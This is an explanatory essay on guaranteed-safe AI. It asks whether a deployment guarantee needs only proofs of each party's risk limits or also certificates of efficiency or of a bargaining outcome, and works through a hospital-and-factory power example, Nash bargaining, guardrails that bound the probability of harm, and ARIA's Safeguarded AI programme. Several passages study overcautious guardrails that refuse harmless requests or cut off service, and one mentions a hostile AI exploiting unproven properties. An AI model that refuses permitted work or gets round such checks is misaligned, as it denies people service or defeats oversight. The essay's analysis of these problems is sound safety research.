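# Whether guaranteed-safe AI needs proofs of efficiency or only proofs of each party's safety constraints

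## What a safety proof says and what an efficiency certificate would add

Guaranteed-safe AI is an approach to AI safety in which a developer deploys an AI system only with a checkable proof that the system stays within agreed limits on risk. The proof is mathematical, so it holds relative to a mathematical description of the world in which the system will act. Supporters intend the approach for systems whose failures would be very harmful, from power grid controllers to future AI systems more capable than the people who oversee them.

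Most guaranteed-safe AI systems affect more than one party, and the parties usually want something from the system besides safety. A proof that nobody's risk exceeds the agreed limit can hold for a system that does almost nothing useful or gives nearly all the benefit to one party. Some would therefore require the developer to supply, as part of the guarantee, a certificate that the system wastes no available benefit or that it carries out the compromise the parties agreed on. Others expect such a certificate to add cost and new ways to fail without making anyone safer. Much of the disagreement is about what each kind of proof establishes.

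### The parts of a safety guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) builds the guarantee from three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect the world. A safety specification formally defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides evidence, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

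In the formal version, a policy π is a rule that takes the system's observations and actions so far and returns a probability for each possible next action. A world model m takes the current state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because the modellers may not know the odds. For example, nobody has good statistics on how a human operator will react to an unusual alarm, so the model can list the possible reactions and leave their probabilities open. The proof must then hold whatever those probabilities are. A specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a policy in a world model. The guarantee is the verifier's finding that ψ(π, m) lies within a permitted range. Dalrymple and colleagues think the risk criteria behind that range should ideally come from collective deliberation.

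The framework uses "safety" broadly to mean the most important requirements of correct behaviour, so the specification can cover more than physical harm. In one of its examples, a data centre with many tenants, the specification includes efficient allocation under business agreements as well as legal compliance and security. The framework therefore allows proofs about benefit, though its definition does not require them.

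Everything the verifier proves depends on the world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple way to quantify that dependence. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a controller that acts once a day for a year, an error probability of one in a million per day allows a probability of about 0.00037 that the policy violates its specification. If the parties tolerate a yearly risk of 0.001, that is more than a third of it.

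The same paper also ranks verifiers by strength, from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof concise enough for people to read and check. It sets the threshold for a strong guarantee at level 8. The safety proofs in this debate belong to level 9. They give a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, meaning that the true probability cannot exceed the bound if the world model is right.

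Computer scientists use the word certificate for data that makes an answer easy to check. In *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms*, Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2011) describe algorithms that take an input x and return an output y together with a witness w, which the user checks. For instance, the factors 83 and 97 are enough to show that 8,051 is not prime. Finding them takes some searching, but anyone can multiply them. The check does not depend on how the program reached its answer, so a faulty or even malicious program may fail to produce a certificate but cannot get a false answer past a correct checker.

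Guaranteed-safe AI relies heavily on this asymmetry. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a British government research programme, Ammann wants AI to do the difficult searching while the checker stays small and trusted. A standard example is the Lyapunov function, which assigns each state of a system a number that keeps falling until the system settles. Finding such a function for a neural network that controls a power grid may take a great deal of computation, but checking it only requires confirming that the number falls. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check a formal proof. The people who depend on the system then need to understand the checker, but not the AI or the proof.

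### Five policies for a shared power supply

With several parties, the specification splits into one requirement for each of them. A constraint proof shows, for a given party i, that

Pr(harm to party i under policy π) ≤ δᵢ

where δᵢ is the highest risk that party i accepts and the probability comes from the world model. If the model leaves some probabilities open, the inequality has to hold in the worst case. Ammann mentions a variant that measures harm against what would have happened had the system done nothing. The simpler absolute limit is enough for the comparison here.

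Suppose an AI system runs a power supply shared by a hospital and a factory. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the £59 million programme whose thesis Ammann wrote, lists a similar task, energy grid balancing, among the domains where it might demonstrate its tools, although its current applications work concentrates on cybersecurity. Each party accepts a yearly risk of a harmful outage of at most 0.001, or one such outage in a thousand years on average. The developer has five candidate policies. The figures are illustrative, and each party states value on its own scale.

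| Policy | Hospital risk | Factory risk | Hospital value | Factory value | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Hospital-first | 0.0002 | 0.0006 | 8 | 2 | Yes |
| Shared | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 6 | 6 | Yes |
| Factory-first | 0.0005 | 0.0001 | 2 | 8 | Yes |
| Aggressive | 0.0005 | 0.004 | 9 | 9 | No |

Aggressive fails because it exposes the factory to four times the risk that the factory accepts. It would give both parties more than any other policy, but no benefit can make up for exceeding a risk limit. The other four policies pass, and the constraint proofs do not distinguish between them. A proof that the hospital's risk stays below 0.001 is equally valid for Hold, which leaves each party with a value of 1, for Shared, which gives each of them 6, and for Hospital-first and Factory-first, which give one party four times as much as the other.

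A policy is Pareto-optimal when no permitted alternative is better for one party and worse for none. Hold fails this test because the other three permitted policies are each better for both parties. Hospital-first, Shared and Factory-first all pass, because switching from any one of them to another makes one party worse off. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, distinguishes Pareto optimality from a weaker property, which rules out an outcome only if some alternative is better for every party. The two tests give the same result for these five policies.

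Requiring a certificate of Pareto optimality would thus rule out Hold as wasteful but not the lopsided policies. Such a certificate compares a policy with every permitted alternative, so it depends on which policies are permitted. If Aggressive counted as an alternative, none of the other four would be Pareto-optimal. If the hospital lowered its own limit to 0.0001, Hold would be the only permitted policy and so trivially optimal. Hold's constraint proofs depend only on Hold and the limits, so they would remain valid whatever other policies the developer had found or missed.

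### From Pareto optimality to one agreed policy

Three policies remain, and the hospital and the factory disagree about which is best. Bargaining theory, the branch of game theory that studies such conflicts, describes the situation by the set of payoffs the parties could reach by agreement and the fallback point, which is what each party gets if they fail to agree. Kıbrıs stresses that an agreement needs everybody's consent, whereas any party can bring about the fallback alone by refusing. No party therefore has reason to accept less than its fallback payoff. A bargaining rule takes the set and the fallback point and returns one outcome.

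The best-known rule comes from the mathematician John Nash. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considers two people who could both gain from working together, and selects the outcome at which the product of their gains over the fallback is largest. With vᵢ(π) for the value of policy π to party i and dᵢ for that party's fallback, the rule for two parties is to maximise

(v₁(π) − d₁) × (v₂(π) − d₂)

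over the permitted policies. Suppose the power supply stays on Hold if the hospital and the factory cannot agree, so that the fallback point is (1, 1). Under Hospital-first the gains are 7 and 1, with a product of 7, and Factory-first yields the same product with the roles reversed. Under Shared both gains are 5 and the product is 25. Hold yields 0. The Nash rule picks Shared by a wide margin. Aggressive would have scored 64, so the order of operations counts: the risk limits have to remove unsafe policies before anyone maximises anything.

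Why a product, and not a sum or something else? As Kıbrıs presents Nash's theorem, the product rule is the only one that meets four conditions:

- The outcome is Pareto-optimal.
- If the problem looks the same from both sides, both parties receive the same.
- The units in which a party states its values do not affect the choice. If the factory multiplied all its figures by ten, its fallback included, every product would grow tenfold and Shared would still come first. Nobody has to decide how much factory output equals one unit of hospital value.
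- Striking out an option that the parties would not have chosen leaves their choice unchanged, so Shared survives the removal of Factory-first.

The theorem assumes that the parties can also agree on lotteries between outcomes, which the list of five policies leaves out.

The example is symmetric between the parties, and maximizing either the total gain or the smallest gain would also select Shared. Real cases will seldom be this easy, and in those cases the choice of rule determines what each party gets.

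### Naming, computing and certifying the outcome

"The system should implement the bargaining solution" can mean that the parties name a rule, that somebody computes which policy the rule selects, or that somebody proves the computation correct. These requirements differ in who has to meet them and in what goes wrong if nobody meets them.

It is up to the parties to name a bargaining rule, and they also need to specify a fallback point, each party's values and the permitted policies. They may want a rule that treats the parties unequally. Kıbrıs describes weighted Nash rules, which raise each party's gain to a power reflecting its bargaining strength before multiplying. If the hospital's weight is p and the factory's is 1 − p, the weighted rule still selects Shared at p = 0.8, but it switches to Hospital-first once p passes about 0.83. A proof can show which policy follows from a given weight,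 but not that the hospital deserves that weight. Ammann lists bargaining solutions among the programme's open research interests, as a way to combine stakeholders' preferences when information about them is partial or uncertain, and most of that interest is in naming a rule and computing its result.

*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, an early design along these lines that davidad has since marked as largely outdated, included a solver, a program that selects a Pareto-optimal bargaining solution. The hospital's accountant could do this by hand for five policies, but the number of options grows fast. A controller that only decided, for each hour of the day, which of the two buildings to serve first would have more than 16 million daily schedules to choose from. With that many options, the parties depend on the solver and may reasonably ask for evidence that its answer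 is right.

A worked example in Nash's paper shows what such evidence could look like. Bill and Jack own nine goods between them and can barter but have no money. Each good either stays with its owner or changes hands, so there are 512 possible deals. In the deal that maximises the product of their gains, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. By Nash's table of values, Bill gains 12 units and Jack gains 5, so the product is 60.

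A sceptic could confirm this by working through all 512 deals, but there is a shorter way, adapted from an idea in Nash's proof. Suppose every unit of Bill's gain counts five times and every unit of Jack's counts twelve times. Then each of the seven goods in the deal raises the total when it changes hands, and each of the two goods left out, Bill's box and Jack's hat, would lower it. This deal therefore has the highest possible total, which is 120. If five times Bill's gain plus twelve times Jack's is at most 120, simple algebra shows that the product of the two gains is at most 60. The weights 5 and 12 are a certificate, because they let a checker confirm the result with nine small sums instead of 512 comparisons, without knowing how anybody found the deal.

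The same method works for the power supply. Shared gives the two parties a total gain of 10, and two gains that add up to at most 10 have a product of at most 25. An efficiency certificate for Shared could therefore be a proof that no permitted policy yields a total gain above 10. This would also establish Pareto optimality, since a policy that was better for one party and worse for neither would have a higher total. The four permitted policies on the list have totals of 0, 8, 10 and 8, which completes the proof. For a realistic system, a proof may be much harder. The barter shortcut works because the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its goods, while in a power supply each switching decision changes the consequences of the next.

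Some of the tools for harder cases exist. Computer scientists often model a controller under uncertainty as a Markov decision process, in which the controller picks an action at each step and chance determines the result. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz, 2024) turns known linear-programming methods into algorithms that return checkable certificates for several requirements at once. A certificate can show either that some policy meets the requirements or that every policy does. The constraint proofs for the hospital and the factory are of the first kind, because they show that the chosen policy meets the requirements. The claim that no permitted policy does better has the form of a claim about every policy. A sequel, *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes*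 (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025), extends the method to a wider class of requirements on behaviour over unlimited time, such as that power always returns after an outage. For optimisation, Oertel's doctoral thesis at Lund University develops a general-purpose system for certifying the answers of combinatorial solvers. The solvers' methods can stay the same, and the checker is formally proved correct.

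Now suppose the parties have agreed on the Nash rule with equal weights and the fallback (1, 1), but a bug in the solver makes it return Hospital-first. The developer attaches valid constraint proofs for both parties, since the risks of 0.0002 and 0.0006 are below the limit of 0.001. If the developer also had to supply an efficiency certificate, they would find that none exists, because Shared scores 25 under the rule and Hospital-first only 7. Without that requirement, the system goes into service with a sound safety guarantee, but the factory receives 2 instead of the 6 it was entitled to under the agreed rule.

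## The case for proving only each party's constraints

If the factory receives 2 when the agreed rule entitled it to 6, it has a legitimate complaint, but it has run no more risk than it accepted. Those who want only constraint proofs would send that complaint to a court or a regulator and keep it out of the safety guarantee. They can argue that a risk limit is a claim about one policy. Adding a claim about how that policy compares with its alternatives cannot lower the risk, and it means more things must be right for the guarantee to mean what it seems to mean. On this view, the parties can settle who gets how much through politics, markets or law.

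No published work appears to make this whole argument. Its steps come from authors who were designing safety guarantees for other reasons, and none of them argues that an efficiency certificate would be a mistake. Dalrymple and colleagues do not ask for one, nor do Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) in *Provably safe systems*, nor do the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors in their papers on bounding the probability of harm. Much of the argument comes from proposals by davidad, who himself favours computing a bargaining solution.

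### One policy in many circumstances

A constraint proof covers a huge number of circumstances but only one policy. davidad (David Dalrymple), the first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, wrote the 2024 version of the Safeguarded AI thesis as the programme's director. It requires the probability of an unsafe course of events to stay below a fixed percentage for every starting condition in an infinite family. This requirement does not involve policies that the developer did not choose.

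The sample specification in the same thesis measures harm against doing nothing. In slightly simplified notation, it requires that

Pr( for some person v: v suffers harm in M(AI, ω) and not in M(nothing, ω) ) < 10⁻⁴

Here M is the world model, and ω is one way of filling in everything unknown, such as the weather, the demand for power and when a transformer fails. For each ω, the model runs twice, once with the AI in control and once with a controller that does nothing. The case counts against the AI only if someone is harmed in the first run who is unharmed in the second. Such cases must have a total probability below one in ten thousand.

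Suppose a single patient depends on the power supply, and the unknowns for the coming year can turn out in 100,000 equally likely ways. If the AI does nothing, an outage harms the patient in 500 of them. A controller that prevents 200 of these outages but causes 5 new ones leaves the patient harmed in 305 cases. The formula counts only the 5 new cases, a probability of 0.00005, so the controller passes. It would fail the simpler absolute limit of 0.001, because its total risk is 0.00305. A second controller prevents 400 outages and causes 15, which leaves the patient harmed in only 115 cases. It still fails the formula, because harm prevented in one case does not offset harm caused in another.

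The formula covers every party at once. If the probability that anyone suffers new harm is below 10⁻⁴, the probability for each party must be too. Separate limits of 10⁻⁴ for each party give a weaker guarantee, because with 20 parties the probability that at least one suffers new harm could be as high as 0.002.

This specification compares a policy with one fixed baseline, doing nothing, which the developer can run through the model like any other controller. The baseline scores exactly 0, so at least one policy always meets the specification, though critics object that this lets idleness pass too easily. An efficiency certificate, by contrast, has to account for every permitted policy, including those nobody has thought of.

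### Guardrails that bound the probability of harm

The claim can be even narrower and cover only a single action. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own. It could serve as a guardrail by estimating the probability that another AI's proposed action would cause various harms. The system would block the action if the estimate exceeded what society is willing to tolerate.

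Such an estimate is difficult when several theories of the world fit the data. Averaging their predictions may obscure the one that correctly predicts harm. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, therefore look for the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. They rank the theories by probability given the data, and keep each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. The guardrail rejects the action if any remaining theory predicts a probability of harm above a threshold C.

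For example, suppose three theories have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and predict harm from some action with probabilities of 0.001, 0.03 and 0.01 respectively. The weighted average is about 0.011. With α = 0.2, the cautious estimate uses the first two theories and excludes the third, because 0.1 is less than a fifth of the total. The cautious estimate is then 0.03. If the threshold is 0.02, a guardrail that uses the average allows the action, while one that uses the cautious estimate rejects it. The paper proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the cautious estimate never falls below the true probability of harm, provided that the true theory is among those considered from the start and α is smaller than δ times the probability that theory had before any data came in.

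A guardrail on single actions needs a much stricter threshold than a limit on a whole policy. As the same paper points out, if each of 25 actions has a 0.1 probability of ending in disaster, the probability of at least one disaster is about 0.93. A power controller that acts every hour takes 8,760 actions a year, so a yearly limit of 0.001 allows each action a probability of roughly one in nine million.

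*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest version of the guardrail, which also uses inaction as its baseline. It withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted log-odds of harm by more than a set amount compared with abstaining. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are their logarithm. If the chance of harm is 1 in 100,000 after abstaining and 1 in 10,000 after answering, then answering raises the odds about tenfold. Unlike the formula in the 2024 thesis, this test compares overall probabilities, so harm prevented offsets harm caused, and the second controller in the power example would pass. The test does not require the released answer to be the most useful one available.

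### Why a proof about alternatives leaves the risk unchanged

A policy's risk depends on the policy and the world, so once the developer has proved that the factory's risk is below 0.001, also proving that the policy is efficient does not change that risk. The efficiency proof can affect risk only if the developer would have deployed a different policy without it. Any replacement must meet the same risk limits, but its risks may be closer to them. For example, an efficiency requirement excludes Hold, one of the five policies for the power supply, which exposes each party to a risk of 0.0001. Its natural replacement, Shared, doubles that risk to 0.0002, which is still acceptable to both parties.

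Those figures are invented, but Bengio and colleagues observed the same trade-off between benefit and risk when they tested their guardrails in a simulation for the 2024 paper. An agent repeatedly chose among ten options with unknown average rewards, and if a reward exceeded a certain level, the simulated device exploded and the run ended. Each run lasted at most 25 steps, and the researchers averaged the results over 10,000 runs. With α close to 0, the cautious guardrail rejected almost everything, so the agent caused few explosions but collected little reward. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely intervened, and the agent collected more reward but often caused explosions. At the loosest threshold, even the reward began to fall because so many runs ended early. The researchers deliberately built a setting in which reward conflicts with safety, so the experiment illustrates the trade-off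 but cannot show how common it is elsewhere.

This step of the argument overlooks that people usually prefer less risk even below the limit they have agreed to. Suppose two policies are equally useful to everybody and both meet the limit, but one has a risk of 0.0009 and the other 0.0001. If the parties' valuations include their own safety, the riskier policy is not Pareto-optimal, and an efficiency requirement would exclude it. A defender of constraint proofs can reply that the parties should then lower the limit to 0.0001. That works if somebody knows the safer policy exists, which a search for better alternatives could reveal.

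Dalrymple and colleagues give a different reason for preferring limits to optima. They exclude specifications that score the state of the world on an unbounded scale, and explain in a footnote that it should be possible to satisfy a specification completely, "in order to relieve optimisation pressure". A controller that must keep the probability of an outage below 0.001 can stop searching once it finds a plan that does so, whereas one told to deliver as much value as possible has no natural stopping point, because a stranger plan might always score higher. The concern is Goodhart's law: a measure that tracks what people want in ordinary conditions may stop doing so once a system optimises for it.

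Read literally, this does not rule out efficiency certificates, because Pareto optimality is a yes-or-no property and Shared satisfies it completely. But the search for such a policy has to optimize the parties' stated values as far as possible, which brings back the pressure the footnote was meant to relieve. How dangerous that pressure is in practice is an empirical question.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that safety needs proof because, by a theorem of Gödel's, if a property of a finite system has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable hostile AI may find that way. A missing proof of efficiency does not create a comparable danger. A better policy may exist, but an attacker cannot use its existence to cause an outage. Someone who controls the solver might exploit the missing proof to take more than their share. The other parties would then lose benefits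 but stay within their risk limits.

### How much of human values a safety proof needs

A proof of safety is only as good as its specification, and human values are notoriously hard to specify. If safety required a complete account of them, the guarantee would have to include the parties' valuations anyway, and adding a proof of efficiency would take little extra work. davidad's Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis is that a much smaller specification is enough. It uses features of trajectories. A trajectory is a finite sequence of events in the world model, and a feature is a number that measures how much of some bad thing the trajectory contains. According to the hypothesis, there is a set of such features, understandable to humans, for which humanity very probably avoids an existential catastrophe if all of them are near 0. The hypothesis also holds that it is feasible, with technology within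 reach of present science, to keep them at 0 with high probability.

The second property matters as much as the first, because a specification that nobody can meet would be useless even if meeting it would make the world safe. The specification in the hypothesis is therefore the kind that Dalrymple and colleagues want, one that a system can satisfy completely.

*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation by Kolly and Segerie that davidad proofread, illustrates the idea with music. You can be confident that your hearing is safe if the sound stays below 80 decibels, even if you don't understand music deeply. A proof that the loudspeakers stay below this limit would not protect anyone's hearing better if it also showed that the band was playing the best possible songs.

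Most of the features would describe violations of boundaries, such as the boundary between a person's body and its surroundings. davidad is optimistic largely because Critch and Garrabrant have tried to define boundaries mathematically. The approach would leave out much that people care about. Kolly and Segerie report an example from davidad in which such a system could protect people from violence and pandemics, which cross the body's boundary from outside, but probably could not be used to stop deaths from cancer, which develops inside it.

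One objection in the discussion of the original post was that people have no formal specification of their wishes, so a formal version is bound to get something wrong. davidad replied that the plan aims for a conservative property that limits some of the most important bad things and secures a baseline of good ones, such as everyone keeping access to enough resources for their previous standard of living. It does not aim for coherent extrapolated volition, which is what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. In davidad's view, laws have a similar role because they draw clear lines around certain harms without describing the good life. The baseline goes beyond limits on harm, but it is still a threshold to reach rather than a quantity to maximise.

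This position is weaker than it may first appear. The post does not list the features, so the hypothesis is still a conjecture. davidad also accepts that a more ambitious account of human values will be necessary in the long run, "on pain of astronomical waste", and presents the plan as a stopgap. It is unclear how long the stopgap has to last. Kolly and Segerie report that davidad is optimistic about finding features that ensure safety for a few weeks, and warn that relying on such a partial solution for decades could be risky. The original post, however, suggests that the top-level policy might run for some decades.

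Conservative specifications have drawbacks even in the short run. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss conditions that are sufficient for safety but not necessary, such as a requirement that the AI have no incentive to influence the outside world. Such conditions exclude many safe and useful policies. For some rules, engineering cannot avoid this problem. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that if no algorithm can decide which outputs of a language model break a rule, a guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permissible ones. The theorem does not show how often this happens in practice. The paper adds that the exclusions can also create risk, for example if a controller cut off a hospital out of caution.

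A conservative specification also makes an efficiency certificate less useful. Suppose an overcautious test wrongly rejects Shared. Among the remaining policies, Hospital-first and Factory-first are both Pareto-optimal, and they tie under the Nash rule. The developer could then supply a valid certificate for either of these lopsided policies, even though the comparison excluded Shared, which is balanced and safe.

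### What else would have to be right

Ammann observes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them. People have to audit these because the proof takes them as given. For a constraint proof, the auditors examine the definition of harm, the risk limits and the part of the world model that predicts harm. For an efficiency certificate, they must also examine every party's valuation of outcomes and, if it certifies a bargaining solution, the bargaining rule and the fallback point. The world model must also predict how much value each party would get from policies that nobody will run.

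Errors in these inputs are harder to guard against than errors in risk estimates. A modeller who is unsure about a risk can overstate it, and the safety proof remains sound. Shared has a risk of 0.0002 for each party, so the modeller could quadruple both figures and the policy would still pass. A comparison between policies has no such safe direction of error. Suppose that each value in the table may be off by up to 1.5 either way, with the fallback fixed at (1, 1). The product of the gains could then be as low as 12.25 under Shared and as high as 21.25 under Hospital-first, so nobody could prove that Shared is the Nash solution, although it may well be.

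Tegmark and Omohundro's design shows that a check can be much simpler if it covers only a safety constraint. They define a provably compliant system as any hardware, software or social system that provably meets a formal specification. Proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in the 1990s, is software that comes with a proof of its own compliance. A "provable contract" is secure hardware that checks compliance before it allows an action, so a DNA synthesis machine, for example, would not operate without a proof of safety. The machine needs only a specification and a proof checker. If it also had to confirm that an order made the best use of the laboratory's capacity, it would need data on what everybody else wanted to synthesise and how much they valued it.

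Some of the extra inputs raise political questions. Kolly and Segerie criticise davidad's plan for relying on a political bargain, and ask who the stakeholders would be, how to represent and weight them, and how to evaluate each one's gains and losses in each scenario. Of the works that bear on this debate, theirs comes closest to an argument against certified bargaining, but they object to the bargain itself, not to a proof that it was computed correctly. Constraint proofs also raise some of these questions, because somebody still has to decide who counts as a party and what limit each one gets, but they don't require weights or full valuations.

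An efficiency certificate leaves the safety proof intact, provided the developer keeps the two separate. If the factory misstates its values, the efficiency certificate may be worthless, but the proof that the factory's risk is below 0.001 still holds. The certificate can still undermine safety indirectly. Auditors have limited time, so the more they spend on valuations, the less they have for the definition of harm. A regulator who sees one certificate covering both claims may also not notice which one rests on weak assumptions.

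### Leaving the division to politics, markets and law

The last step is the claim that other institutions can divide the benefits. Tegmark and Omohundro compare safety proofs to drug approval, in which society agrees on standards and developers must show that their products meet them. The difference is that hardware would enforce the AI standards automatically. They treat incentives separately, suggesting that networks of provable contracts could make participants bear the costs they impose on others, and they list governance among the problems still to solve. The 2024 Safeguarded AI thesis likewise assigns these matters to a "sociotechnical gate", where groups of stakeholders would deliberate about acceptable risks, suggest bargaining solutions and decide whether to deploy a system.

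This division of labour makes most sense where a mistake about benefits is easier to repair than a mistake about safety. If the solver's bug puts Hospital-first into service, the factory can demand compensation or a new contract, and the developer can switch to Shared the following month. But no court can undo a death in an outage. The argument is weaker if the factory never learns that it was entitled to more, and so cannot sue, or if the system gives one party so much power that courts and legislatures can no longer correct the outcome. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves warn that no amount of technical safety work will suffice if the first company to build superintelligence can capture its national government.

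Bengio and colleagues also treat lost benefit as a problem they need to address. The first open problem they list in the 2024 paper is how to limit overcautiousness, including whether one can bound how much avoiding harm hampers the agent. Such a bound would be weaker than a proof of optimality, but it would still be a guarantee about benefit.

davidad goes further. In an answer that Kolly and Segerie reproduce, davidad proposes to collect goals from several stakeholders, and even differing world models, and to choose among the Pareto-optimal policies by a bargaining solution. Decision-makers would be more willing to join a coalition for safer AI, on this view, if they could see how it would govern the result to everyone's advantage. Under the original plan, the stakeholders would then review the solver's choice and decide by some collective procedure, such as a weighted majority vote, whether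 to deploy it.

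## The case for a certified bargaining outcome

davidad's idea of letting stakeholders vote on a bargaining outcome dates from *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, which appeared in December 2022. The design relies on a solver, and the stakeholders have no independent way to check its answer. An efficiency certificate would fill that gap.

### How the Open Agency Architecture reaches a bargain

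In the process davidad describes, an agenda-setting system first helps stakeholders' representatives agree on which principles and outcomes are open to negotiation. AI services called elicitors then help the stakeholders express what they want in the formal language of the world model. Some elicitors look for loopholes by generating courses of events that satisfy everything the stakeholders have written down but that they would probably hate. The stakeholders can then correct their statements before anything optimises for them.

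Next, reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, searches for policies that do well under various weightings of the stated preferences. A verified simulator tests each candidate policy under pessimistic scenarios. In the power supply example, each weighting divides the total weight between the hospital's value and the factory's. Shared has the highest weighted value if the hospital's share is between one third and two thirds, Hospital-first if it is above two thirds, and Factory-first if it is below one third.

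A bargaining solver then calculates how much each stakeholder would gain from each policy and "selects a Pareto-optimal bargaining solution". It can also choose randomly between policies, which helps when no single policy is balanced enough. For this it uses a public source such as drand, a service that regularly publishes random numbers anyone can verify. Suppose the training never found Shared. Hospital-first and Factory-first then tie under the Nash rule, each with a product of 7. Tossing a fair coin between them gives each party an expected value of 5, a gain of 4 over the fallback, so the product rises to 16. Because the toss is public, the operator cannot keep tossing in private until the preferred side comes up.

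Finally, the stakeholders receive reports on the proposed policy and on where the world is heading without it, and vote on whether to deploy.

davidad does want proofs in this process. One hypothesis in the post is that a formally verified program could establish bounds on how well a policy performs, relative to the world model and to what the stakeholders want. Untrusted AI could speed up this program but could not change its verdict. The stakeholders would thus have proofs about the safety and performance of the chosen policy, but the post does not ask for a proof that the solver chose correctly.

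If the earlier bug made the solver return Hospital-first, the verified bounds would correctly put the factory's value at 2. The reports would list this beside the factory's value of 1 under Hold, the status quo, so the faulty choice would look like an improvement for everyone. The factory would learn of its loss only if somebody found Shared by other means, and even then a weighted majority could outvote the factory.

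### Bargaining in ARIA's programme

davidad took the idea to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the British funding agency behind Safeguarded AI. The solver no longer appears as a component in the 2024 thesis, where bargaining became one of the tasks of the sociotechnical gate. davidad wanted the gate because a recipe for AI that provably follows any specification is dangerous if the people affected had no say in the specification. The stakeholders' bargaining solutions were meant to help train policies that serve several objectives and can still be certified. The gate would also use the safety guarantees to assure that benefits exceed risks in expectation. A revised version of the thesis keeps the bargaining solutions but drops that last requirement.

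In October 2024, ARIA offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams for up to 18 months of work on such questions. Its call for proposals includes two technical problems under bargaining. One is how to combine reach-avoid specifications, which require a system to reach some goal while avoiding certain states. The hospital might demand full power within an hour of a fault without any interruption to its operating theatres, while the factory demands the same for its furnaces. An aggregation method would turn such demands into a single score for each course of events. The other is how to find, in a reasonable number of iterations, the policy on the Pareto frontier (the set of all Pareto-optimal policies) that implements the bargaining solution.

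Both problems concern naming or computing the outcome. The call does allow for proofs, since it invites mathematical theories that could serve as specifications for training AI to verify safety. A verifier could check a bargaining rule written in that form.

One of the six teams that ARIA funded works on aggregating safety preferences. Markus Brill leads it, and the other members are Niclas Boehmer, Paul Goldberg, Davide Grossi, Jobst Heitzig and Wesley Holliday. They use social choice theory, which studies how to turn individual preferences into collective decisions. The project's 2026 papers are mostly about what people will accept, and much less about which acceptable outcome is best.

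*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) studies a developer who can mix several versions of a system, such as by sending 90% of the traffic to one and 10% to another. Each stakeholder privately scores the versions and has a minimum score, but only answers yes or no to a proposed mixture. As the proportions shift from a version the stakeholder accepts to one they reject, the answer changes only once, so the algorithm can locate the change by repeatedly halving the interval. It can then work out exactly which mixtures that stakeholder accepts. The algorithm either finds a mixture that everybody accepts or establishes that none exists, in which case the developer needs better versions.

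In one example, each version fails at least one stakeholder, but all three accept a mixture of versions weighted 25%, 60% and 15%. The method never requires anyone's full valuation, and it stops at the first mixture that everyone accepts. If the hospital and the factory each accept any policy worth at least 2 to them, the method could stop at Hospital-first.

Sometimes the requirements conflict. Teh and Goldberg (2026), in *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, describe a cautious chatbot that answers 0.1% of risky prompts harmfully and refuses 15% of harmless requests, and a permissive one that answers 0.9% harmfully and refuses 3%. A safety team allows at most 0.5% harmful replies, and a customer allows at most 10% refusals. Sending 55% of conversations to the cautious version and the rest to the permissive one satisfies both. If a regulator then caps harmful replies at 0.3%, at least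 75% of conversations must go to the cautious version, but the customer's limit permits only about 58%.

Teh and Goldberg propose the mixture that minimises an average of the stakeholders' violations, each measured as the distance to the boundary of what that stakeholder accepts. If the average puts extra weight on large violations, this mixture sends two thirds of conversations to the cautious version, and the rate of harmful replies is about 0.37%, which exceeds the regulator's cap. Someone who treats risk limits as absolute would refuse to deploy this system, but Teh and Goldberg point out that keeping the current system is also a choice and may violate somebody's limit too.

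In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask which options deserve collective consent and leave the final choice among them to a later stage. They would exclude an option if too few people approve of it, if it burdens a minority disproportionately, or if a decisively better option exists. Under their basic rule for minorities, a group with 30% of the votes can block an option if all its members disapprove of it and prefer more than 70% of the options to it. People can trace each exclusion to particular voters or to a better option.

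Suppose the hospital and the factory each approve only of policies worth at least 5 to them. Shared is the only permitted policy that both approve of, so the principle about better options excludes the other three. Comparing Hospital-first with Shared is enough to check that Hospital-first is excluded. This is the closest the project's papers come to an efficiency certificate, but it supplies evidence for rejecting an option. Certifying Shared itself as the bargaining solution would require ruling out every alternative.

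The project also supported two researchers who co-wrote *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (2026), which treats two methods of training AI on human preferences as voting rules. One of the methods, Nash learning from human feedback, is named after the Nash equilibrium and is unrelated to Nash's bargaining rule.

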